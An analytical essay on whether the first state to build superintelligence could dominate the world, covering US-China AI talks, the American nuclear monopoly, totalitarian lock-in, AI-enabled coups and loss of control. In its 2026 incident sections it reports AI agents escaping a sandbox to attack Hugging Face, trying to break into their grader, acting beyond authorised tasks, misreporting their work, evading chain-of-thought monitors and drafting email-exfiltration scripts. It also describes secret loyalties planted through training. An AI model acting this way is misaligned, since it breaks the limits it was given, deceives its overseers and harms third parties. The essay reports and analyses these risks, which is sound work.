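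Superintelligence would make distance and democratic promises less reassuring to rivals. Drones and hackers can cross oceans, and a promise from an elected government may last only until the next election. China and Russia would resist an American bid for dominance anyway, since a victorious democracy might want to replace their governments.

Democracies would probably resist a Chinese lead harder than an American one, and they produce most of the equipment needed to make advanced chips. An embargo would therefore threaten an authoritarian state in the lead more than a democratic one, which would have more to fear from sabotage, because China and Russia have skilled hackers and it is easier to get information about American companies' data centres than Chinese ones. An embargo is the more serious handicap early in the race, when the leading state still needs more chips. Country B's political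 system could thus put it at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with how well it governs.

### Talks between the United States and China

China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI in 2023, as SCMP's *AI deal shows China and US can work together on tech regulation* reported. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to AFP's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

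On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed that the US and China alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such alerts and to hold a further dialogue by November. *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (AP, 2026) also quotes Trump on sharing: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, well over the seven months Epoch AI measured. Chinese leaders would have more reason to worry if they believed his estimate.

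The channel was still not working in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions on its own. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where "SI" is his preferred abbreviation for AI. A leader who believes that will rate racing alone highly.

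The US-China agreement on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account says that AI should stay under human control but mentions no limits on military systems, the Czech site Centrum.cz reports in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a human would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves everything a machine recommends looks much the same from outside as one who considers each recommendation.

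The promise is also limited to the use of AI in war, so it would not slow a race to develop superintelligence even if both sides kept it. To slow that race, each country would need to know what the other's laboratories were training. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that neither country's rules place an independent evaluator inside a laboratory during training. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the binding rules apply to companies that offer AI to the public, so a laboratory that kept its most powerful system to itself might escape them. The next round of talks was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News.

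## Whether a state would use a decisive advantage, and could keep it

Suppose the talks and sabotage both fail, and one country becomes able to disarm all the others. It would become a singleton only if its government decided to use that power and then held on to what it won. The United States was in a roughly similar position between 1945 and 1949, when no other state had nuclear weapons, and it did not take over the world.

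### The American nuclear monopoly

The US nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looked for most of the time it lasted. The United States had about 9 bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In the early years, crews needed about two days to assemble a bomb, and only around 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon estimated what an attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. It expected the bombs to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% and kill about 2.7 million people. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the Second World War and had still won. The committee didn't expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender, or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

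The United States probably never had a decisive strategic advantage, but Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* that it may have been able to get one. It could have built bombs as fast as possible, then threatened to destroy any other country's nuclear programme, and carried out the threat if necessary. The American arsenal grew to about 1,200 bombs by 1953, after the first Soviet test frightened the government into expanding production. The arsenal of the 1940s was therefore small partly because of American restraint, though its size was also a reason for that restraint.

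Other well-known people shared Bertrand Russell's wish for the United States to use its nuclear advantage. John von Neumann, one of the creators of game theory, favoured a first strike. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition in Britain, told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany. Two months later Stalin blockaded West Berlin, apparently not much afraid of the American nuclear monopoly. President Truman responded by flying in food and coal for almost a year.

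The American government also tried a gentler way of using its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations for an international agency that would control uranium and thorium mines and nuclear technology. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The permanent members of the Security Council would give up their vetoes on nuclear matters, so that none of them could block its own punishment for cheating. If the Baruch Plan had succeeded, the agency would have been something like a limited singleton, created by agreement.

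Stalin had good reasons to refuse the Baruch Plan. The United States and its allies could easily outvote him in both the Security Council and the General Assembly, and the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage while everyone else submitted to inspection. The Soviet Union had also started a crash programme in August 1945, so accepting the plan meant giving up a bomb it expected to have. The Soviet counter-proposal would have required the Americans to destroy their bombs first and left the details of inspection until later.

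Bostrom recalls that in 1986 President Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union. Gorbachev thought the offer was a trick, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. A country that led in AI and offered to share would probably meet the same disbelief.

### Which reasons for restraint would remain

A state with a decisive advantage has enough weapons by definition, so a shortage of them would not restrain it. But a state that had only just built superintelligence might have very few weapons, as the United States had very few atomic bombs in 1946, and could lose its lead before it built more.

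The expected death toll probably restrained Truman more. He stopped the atomic bombing after Nagasaki and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. This restraint would be much weaker if domination were nearly bloodless. Shulman (2011) argues that after a fast intelligence explosion, securing the leading power's monopoly would kill far fewer people and use far fewer resources than preserving the US nuclear monopoly would have. Bostrom imagines a country that can disarm all the others by pressing a button, without hurting anybody. A president who refused to destroy 70 cities might press that button, particularly if his advisers told him that an enemy would soon have one too.

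The United States also thought it had more time. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most likely have its first bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government that expects a long monopoly has little reason to start a terrible war early. In AI, public tests make the gap between rivals easier to see.

A government that expected to lose its lead within months would be under more pressure to act but would have less time to agree on a plan. It might also not know when to act, because, as IAPS points out, supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities rather than on reaching a particular date or threshold. A cautious government could wait so long for a wider gap that it lost its lead.

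Moral and political limits are harder to assess. In April 1950 NSC-68, the American government's main review of Cold War strategy, rejected a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. It said that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant, and that the attack was unlikely to force a surrender. Because NSC-68 gave both reasons, it doesn't show whether moral objections alone would have been enough to rule out an attack.

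### Why people might hesitate where an AI would not

Bostrom thinks an AI that had gained a decisive advantage for itself might be less hesitant to use it than a human organisation would be, partly because people and states usually value additional resources less as they acquire more. For example, a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times as large.

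Suppose a country controls a quarter of the world's resources, and an attack would either win it the rest or leave it with nothing. If its ruler values every unit of resources equally, attacking is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 25%. If the value of resources to the ruler rises with their square root, the chance must be above √0.25, or 50%. A ruler who thinks the country's present position is worth 90% as much as owning the world would need a chance above 90%. An AI could easily value every unit of resources equally, like the first ruler.

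This caution protects other countries only while victory is in doubt. If superintelligence raised the chance of success to 99.9%, all three rulers would attack. Waiting can also be dangerous. If the second ruler sees a 40% chance of losing everything to a rival that catches up, holding back is worth only 60% as much as before, and the chance of success needed to justify an attack falls from 50% to 30%.

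People also don't always choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Some settle for a result that is good enough, and some refuse to do certain things whatever they might gain. A president, for example, may believe that presidents don't start wars of conquest. Uncertainty makes people more cautious, because even successful revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised.

Bostrom adds that conspirators have to worry that some of them could later exclude the rest, as could happen in a winning trading bloc. This gives each of them a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI with one set of goals would not have this problem, but an AI running as millions of separate copies might if the copies' goals diverged.

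A government with an obedient superintelligence would fall between a human organisation and an AI acting for itself. Its leaders would still have human values and might refuse to attack on principle. But their AI could reduce their uncertainty about the outcome, and they would need fewer human collaborators who might turn on them. Bostrom concludes that a future power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than the United States was.

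The leaders might also have respectable motives. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) consider the danger that states will fail to cooperate on something that could destroy them all, such as a cheap doomsday weapon. One precaution they suggest is to favour paths of development that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. It might take control of the dangerous technology, or monitor everyone closely enough to stop its use. This could save humanity in an emergency. But a government that wanted to dominate anyway could easily use the same argument as an excuse, and its leaders might sincerely believe it.

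### Whether elected governments would hold back

The United States is the only country that has had a nuclear monopoly, so there is no dictatorship to compare it with. Hitler would very probably have been less restrained. Stalin's case is less clear, since he imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe but generally avoided direct war with the United States.

Elected governments have conquered other peoples when it required little sacrifice. Britain and France ruled the world's two largest colonial empires while holding competitive elections at home. The United States took about half of Mexico's territory in 1848 and the Philippines fifty years later. The people it conquered could not vote in its elections, and the wars did little harm to most of its own voters. If superintelligence again let states conquer with little sacrifice, elections alone might not stop them.

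An elected government faces more obstacles than a dictator. It needs money from a legislature, and an official who objects can go to a newspaper or a court without fearing for their life. A dictator has to satisfy a much smaller group. But secrecy can remove some of these obstacles. Congress paid for the Manhattan Project even though very few of its members knew what the money was for, and Truman learned the details only after he became president.

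The political system probably matters more here than at any earlier step, because technology no longer prevents the state from dominating and the outcome depends mainly on what its rulers choose. If a state could safely disarm all its rivals without killing anyone, there is perhaps a 40% chance that an elected government would do so within a few years, and a 75% chance that a dictatorship would. If these guesses are right, a dictatorship's lack of restraint would make it more likely to complete this step, so premise 6 holds here.

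### Why the worst dictatorships did not last

To keep control of the world, a state would have to avoid whatever ended earlier totalitarian governments. "The Totalitarian Threat", economist Bryan Caplan's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), examines those governments. They try to remake their subjects as willing servants, which takes an official ideology, a single party, police terror, and control of the media, the army and the economy. Caplan reports that such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century.

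Caplan thinks the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones did not last very long. Nazi Germany fell after twelve years, when it lost the war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death China let people lead fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy. In extracts from his chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that succession largely determines how long totalitarian rule lasts. A founder's successors may not share his convictions, and seeing freer and richer countries demoralises them further. *Stable totalitarianism*, an online overview, also lists popular resistance among the usual causes of collapse.

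Caplan therefore worries most about technology that would solve the problem of succession, and about a world government, which would leave no freer countries for comparison. The first state to build superintelligence might get both. On Econlib (2008), he quoted his estimate of a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand. He admitted that the estimate involved guesswork, and he made it long before the current progress in AI. He also warned that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could make totalitarianism more likely. This is a serious objection to giving anyone a decisive advantage for the sake of stability.

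Totalitarian governments also blunder into disasters, partly because their people hide bad news, as in country B. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. Caplan adds that totalitarian methods work well for goals that need only brute force or mobilising vast resources. Holding down a disarmed world might be such a goal, and without foreign rivals a singleton could survive many blunders.

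### Ruling without willing subjects

Even Stalin needed soldiers, clerks and informers, and rulers have fallen when such people stopped cooperating. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces let them pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In August 1991 elite troops in Moscow refused to storm the Russian parliament, and a coup by hardline communists collapsed.

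*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that roughly human-level AI, even without superintelligence, would be enough to free a government from depending on people's cooperation. Some coups and revolutions succeed because the army or police join in or stand aside. That could no longer happen if loyal AI systems did every essential job, from commanding troops to running power stations. Other revolts succeed against forces that stay loyal, but a government with overwhelming military superiority could defeat those.

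AI would also make surveillance much more thorough. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and more than 170,000 informers for a population of 16 million, together about one for every 60 people. Finnveden and colleagues calculate that in 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain or more cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, a full-time artificial watcher for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times world economic output.

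But the price of computing has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A sixfold fall would still leave a bill of about $117 trillion, while a 300-fold fall would reduce it to about $2.3 trillion, less than the world now spends on its armed forces. A government could also spend far less by watching only for people who might build weapons or a rival AI, or leave for space. It might then let people say whatever they liked.

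AI might also solve the problem of succession. It could speed up medical research until people no longer died of old age, or it could rule in the founder's place, since an AI doesn't age and its owners can store copies in many places. Writers disagree about how much this would help. Caplan thinks succession changed the Soviet Union and China more than anything else, but *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

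Sandberg's result may mislead if applied to a dictator with an automated army. Suppose a dictator has an 8% chance of losing power to his enemies each year and a 2% chance of dying naturally. He would stay in power for ten years on average, and ending ageing would add only two and a half. If a loyal automated army cut the risk from his enemies to 0.1%, he would stay in power for about 48 years with ageing and 1,000 years without it. These numbers are invented, but they show that removing one threat makes removing the other much more valuable.

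### Keeping the same values

A ruler who lived for centuries could still change his mind, and an AI's goals could shift as it learned about the world. Finnveden and colleagues think a government could guard against both by storing its founding values digitally. Extra copies would reduce the risk of errors. If each copy of an instruction has an independent 1% chance of damage, a majority of three copies will be damaged about 0.03% of the time, and a majority of five about 0.001%.

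The government could store whole artificial minds in this way, as well as written rules. When it faced a question its founders never considered, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, give them the facts in different orders and see whether they agreed. Other AI systems could check the ones that had been working for years and reset any that had drifted from the original goals.

Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution with unchallenged economic and military power could probably preserve its values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They are more confident that it could store its values and defend itself than that its AI systems would stay loyal. They discuss whether this is feasible but say little about how likely anyone is to try it. But a government could begin by securing itself for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few centuries,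 so it would not have to commit to a million years at the start.

The same methods could preserve a democracy. A world government might permanently protect basic rights and leave everything else open to change by voting. Bostrom also thinks that surveillance and mind control could make a singleton "perpetually stable". The winning state would therefore have great influence over which political system lasted. That is a good reason to care who wins, even if every kind of government is equally able to win.

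### How such an order could still fail

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* calls permanent rule "a tall order", because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. A state that already dominated the whole world would have no outside competition, but it would still face internal resistance and social change, and its own systems could fail.

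Storing many copies protects only against independent errors. If all the copies have the same flaw from their training, they will agree on the wrong answer. The government could use AI systems trained in different ways, but those might also understand its goals differently. Finnveden and colleagues are least sure about hacking. A world that depended on one central system might collapse after a single attack that a divided world would have survived.

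The rulers could also fall out with one another, and they would have less reason to stay united once there was no foreign enemy left. Loyal machines would not help if the quarrel was over whose orders they should obey. A single dictator would avoid this problem, but nobody could overrule him if he went mad.

Values can also change among people who have every reason to defend the system. Nikita Khrushchev and Deng Xiaoping served Stalin and Mao for decades, then undid much of what those leaders had done. To prevent such changes, a government could forbid its citizens and AI systems to think about certain questions, or halt technological progress so that no new questions came up. Its rulers would then give up much of what made superintelligence attractive, including inventions that might keep them alive. A government that allowed more research would run a greater risk of changing.

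A world government would need to keep its risk of collapse below about 0.07% a year to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years. For a million years, the limit would be about 0.00007%, and no one could test a new system well enough to show that its risk was that small. Claims about trillions of years therefore deserve a lot of doubt. But premise 5 requires far less time. A dictatorship that lasted 200 years would outlive everyone it had conquered, and their grandchildren too. It would have a better than even chance of lasting that long even if its risk of collapse were 0.3% a year.

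## Whether the first state's government would stay in charge

A state could rule the world for 200 years only if it kept control of its superintelligence. A few of its citizens might seize the system and gain the state's lead over other countries. The government might also lose control to the AI, in which case no state would be dominant.

### How a few people could take over a democracy

Suppose country A, the democracy, builds superintelligence first. A's constitution works because enough people follow the law when a leader tells them to break it. For example, in December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers were reluctant to use force, enough members got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon lifted it after about six hours.

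*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways soldiers and police restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or stand aside while somebody else does, if it treats them or the people they come from too badly. They can also refuse particular orders. AI loyal to the government would weaken both checks on an elected president as much as on a dictator.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three conditions that would make a takeover easier. The simplest is AI loyal to a person instead of an institution. A president might insist, perhaps during a war, that military AI follow the commander-in-chief's orders without question. In Gultasli's interview *Tom Davidson*, Davidson says that officials ordered to carry out mass surveillance would probably question its legality and stall, whereas AI trained for "complete obedience" would not.

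An AI's loyalty could also be secret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Davidson and his co-authors, who compare such an AI to a human spy who pretends to serve the public while working for somebody else. An engineer might give a single model a secret loyalty by tampering with its training. If the laboratory then used that model to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. After a few generations, the army might be buying robots that secretly obeyed someone else.

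The third condition is exclusive access to the best systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model and start using it for their own purposes. The model could plan, hack and design weapons for them while everyone else, including the government, had last year's AI. Davidson thinks companies may keep their best systems for their own research, which could leave a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of them. A company can improve its software without constructing new buildings, so outsiders might not notice how far ahead it was.

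A traditional coup needs many plotters, and any of them might talk. If each has a 1% chance of giving the plot away, 300 plotters have about a 5% chance of keeping it secret, while five have about a 95% chance. The plotters might not work for the army or the laboratory, since Forethought includes cyberattacks among the ways to take over an automated army.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to train their systems to refuse to help with coups, including the systems they use internally and those they sell to governments. They also want auditors to look for hidden loyalties in these systems, and security strong enough to stop any one employee from secretly changing a model. Several independent groups would have access to the most powerful capabilities, so that none had a monopoly. Governments would make rules to prevent one person from controlling too much of the army's AI.

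These safeguards are probably easiest to agree on now, while nobody knows who would be able to seize power, and most influential people would lose if someone else did. But they conflict with protecting a lead. Merging A's laboratories into one secret project would make theft harder, but it would also give one group all the best AI and leave fewer people able to see how the group used it. A rule against helping with coups also needs a definition of a coup. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a legislature may each claim to be defending the law, and whoever trained the AI would have decided in advance which of them it would help.

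So a state may build superintelligence under one political system and use it under another. If a general or a chief executive seized A's superintelligence, a dictator would hold A's lead, and people abroad would no longer be protected by the greater restraint of elected governments. B seems much less likely to become a democracy, because a group that used loyal AI to overthrow its rulers would have little reason to hold elections.

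If A built superintelligence with safeguards no better than today's, and the AI followed instructions, there is perhaps a one in ten chance that somebody would use it to end democracy in A within a few years. This is a guess, because nobody has yet attempted such a coup.

### How a state could lose control to its AI

All these plotters need AI that obeys somebody. In a loss of control, it obeys nobody.

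Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding the results they like, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so the system may learn a goal that earns the same rewards but isn't the one they had in mind. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has plenty of resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes one warning that a machine could therefore resist attempts to turn it off, and another that AIs in need of energy might take over the electricity grid. Developers can retrain a weak system that has the wrong goal, but a superintelligence might be able to stop them from doing so.

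In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would probably lead to human extinction. They think the field understands little about how its AI systems work and has no robust way to steer them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

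One plan Barnett and Scher examine is for the US government to race to advanced AI and then control its development everywhere. The project would have to keep its lead, avoid war and turn that lead into a decisive advantage. These are roughly the steps in the argument that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the world. Barnett and Scher add that the project would also have to avoid losing control of the AI and prevent an authoritarian power grab at home.

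If superintelligent AI would by default pursue its own goals, a state that built it to dominate the world would probably defeat its own purpose. To overcome every other state, the first state would need AI that can outwit foreign governments and defeat their armed forces. An AI with its own goals could do the same to the state that built it. If the United States built such an AI first, it would have used its lead to create a more dangerous opponent than China.

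Barnett and Scher rate this plan against three other futures. In their table, misuse includes terrorists making biological weapons, and bad lock-in means lasting harm such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| American race for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as now | High | High | Mid | Mid |
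| States threaten to sabotage one another's AI | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are their own judgements, and they mostly cite other people's work for the claim that loss of control is the default. Somebody who thought AI was fairly easy to control could change only the first column, and an American race to superintelligence would still look dangerous because of war and lock-in.

A cautious government could try to dominate with weaker AI that designs weapons but can't act on its own. That might work for a while, but a rival willing to build the more capable and less controllable system could overtake it, so caution is hardest to maintain when the race is close.

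### Why haste raises the risk

Suppose a laboratory takes twelve months to develop each new system and two months to test it, so testing takes a seventh of the total time. If AI cuts development to three months but people still need two months for testing, testing takes 40% of the total. A rival that skipped the tests could then produce a new system every three months instead of every five, so the temptation to skip them grows as development speeds up.

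More generations also mean more chances to make a mistake. If each new system has a 5% chance of a serious flaw that the tests miss, a laboratory that builds ten systems has about a 40% chance of building at least one with such a flaw.

A long lead would reduce the pressure to rush. If A is six months ahead and finds a serious flaw, it can spend several months on a fix and still be first. But A has to know how long its lead is, and a government that overestimates its rival will cut that work short unnecessarily.

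Companies do sometimes slow down. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks so that monitoring and security could keep up with the risks. A two-week pause would use up only about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, so it doesn't show what a company or a government would do if safety required a year-long pause.

### What AI agents did in 2026

OpenAI had reason to worry. In July 2026 it was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into computers. Some of the agents escaped from their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data. They also tried to break into the system grading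 them. The attack took place between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

OpenAI called the agents' actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. He called this a significant loss of control (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*).

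OpenAI has since disclosed six more incidents in its first reports under a new disclosure policy (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later it described another four, including two that it rated critical and that had taken months to discover (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents from both companies had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

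On 20 September an OpenAI research model that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run. That was fast enough this time, but a superintelligence could do a great deal in that long.

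Eight days later, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

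Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that the model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Jain said it was hard to get the balance right. An agent that keeps looking for ways round an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are deliberate safeguards. A state that wanted AI to find flaws in a rival's defences would want this persistence.

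These events show that some of the most advanced systems in the world break explicit limits, that their developers don't always notice at the time, and that an agent's own report of its work can't always be trusted. Estimating how often this happens would also require knowing how many tasks went well.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about superintelligence. An expert quoted in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says agents optimise for completing the task and don't reliably understand limits that a human employee would take for granted. That account fits the attack on Hugging Face and doesn't require the agents to have any lasting wish for power. People regained control each time, and OpenAI said the attack hadn't affected Hugging Face's customer data or services. Developers might fix the fault long before anybody builds superintelligence,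 but if they don't, it could be impossible to correct in a far more capable system.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. That would be a serious problem for a government whose army and power stations depended on AI, though it would fall well short of ruling the world.

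### The case that control is achievable

There is some evidence that alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, can keep up as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, was less likely to violate security and safety restrictions than the earlier, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that greater ability doesn't always make AI harder to control. OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran after the attack on Hugging Face, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

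Developers can learn from failures too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that appeared when staff used a model trained for long tasks. The company's existing tests had missed these failures, so it paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests and improve the training. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its safety test results. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out less than two months later, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

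AI might also do much of the safety research, so that methods for controlling it improved as fast as its abilities. Barnett and Scher ask which safety research a national project should automate first. But the researchers would have to trust the AI's work. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra warns that a model could alter test results or give misleading accounts of experiments, and that such faults might look like ordinary work and affect later models.

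According to the same safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, so an unchanged score means that OpenAI is losing ground.

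That seems somewhat too gloomy. OpenAI said the evidence of evasion by GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests in which the company had told the model to evade the monitors. But OpenAI accepted the more general point in a September revision of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), acknowledging that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Fixing one fault may also cause another. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts that would secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training intended to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in the text they read.

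Developers can reduce particular kinds of bad behaviour in systems that they can test, stop and retrain. Nobody knows whether the same methods would work on a system that could tell when it was being tested. If a state built superintelligence in a close race within the next ten years, a one in four chance that it would lose control of the system seems reasonable. Barnett and Scher would put the chance much higher, and many AI developers would put it lower.

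### Whether the political system makes either failure less likely

In a democracy, outsiders are more likely to find out that something is wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the fixes. In country B, a laboratory director might hide such a flaw from the leadership, and no newspaper would report it.

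This oversight still depends heavily on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that AGI must be "democratically governed" and that this requires an informed public debate. But OpenAI decides how much to tell the public about its most advanced work, so voters may not know about a system they would object to.

Democratic government is also slow. Davidson imagines political crises and new technologies arriving ten times as fast as they used to, so that taking one day to make a decision is like taking ten days before. A legislature that needs two years to pass a law might finish long after an intelligence explosion. Giving one trusted leader emergency powers would speed up decisions but also create the conditions for a coup. Davidson prefers to have AI advise governments and negotiate between them while people make the final decisions. This could work well with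 AI that people have good reason to trust, but it would make a loss of control worse.

B's rulers can stop a laboratory in a day, without a vote or a court hearing. This could be a great advantage in an emergency, but only if someone tells them about it. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, the plant's managers first told their superiors that it was intact, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to admit the accident publicly. Chinese leaders have said that AI must stay under human control, and they have a strong interest in this because a system outside human control would also be outside the Party's control.

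Authoritarian rulers also fear coups, with good reason. Many have kept rival security forces to watch one another, and B's leader could do the same with AI systems from separate laboratories. But he would probably want all of them to be loyal to him personally, which is the first condition Davidson and his co-authors warn about. In the United States, the greater danger may come from the companies, because they own the best AI.

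Democracy therefore probably helps somewhat against loss of control, mainly because bad news is more likely to reach leaders. If the chance of losing control is one in four for A, it might be one in three for B. However, A has more to lose from a coup, because B would still be a dictatorship if its leader lost power to one of his generals. If A also has a one in ten chance of a coup when control holds, its elected government would have about a two in three chance of still being in charge.

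## Whether the West should try to be first

Many people who want the West to be first accept that a Western government might lose control of its superintelligence, but think that leaving the technology to a dictatorship would be worse.

### The case for Western leadership

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner makes the political case for the West to be first. He argues that a dictator with superintelligence could command obedient robot soldiers and police, and use near-perfect lie detectors to find anyone disloyal. He points to China's camps for Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong. He admits that China's rulers might leave other countries alone, but he doesn't want to depend on that.

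He says he supports democracy because he doesn't know which values are right, not simply because he thinks Western values are better. A free society can try different values and correct its mistakes. A ruler who could crush all opposition would impose his own plan on humanity, including any flaws in it.

He also argues that a large lead would give developers time for safety. They may need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or use much of their computing power for alignment. A country with a two-year lead could do this and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead could not. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful", because any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by cheating. He would negotiate with China only once the United States was clearly going to win. *The three main doctrines on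 the future of AI* quotes his terms, under which the United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on who could build it.

Dario Amodei began with a similar position. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Allied democracies would build AI quickly and keep the best chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

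In January 2026, Amodei was still arguing against selling chips to China. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his reasoning that China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for AI would probably fall within those years. He also wanted laws to stop democratic governments from abusing AI. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

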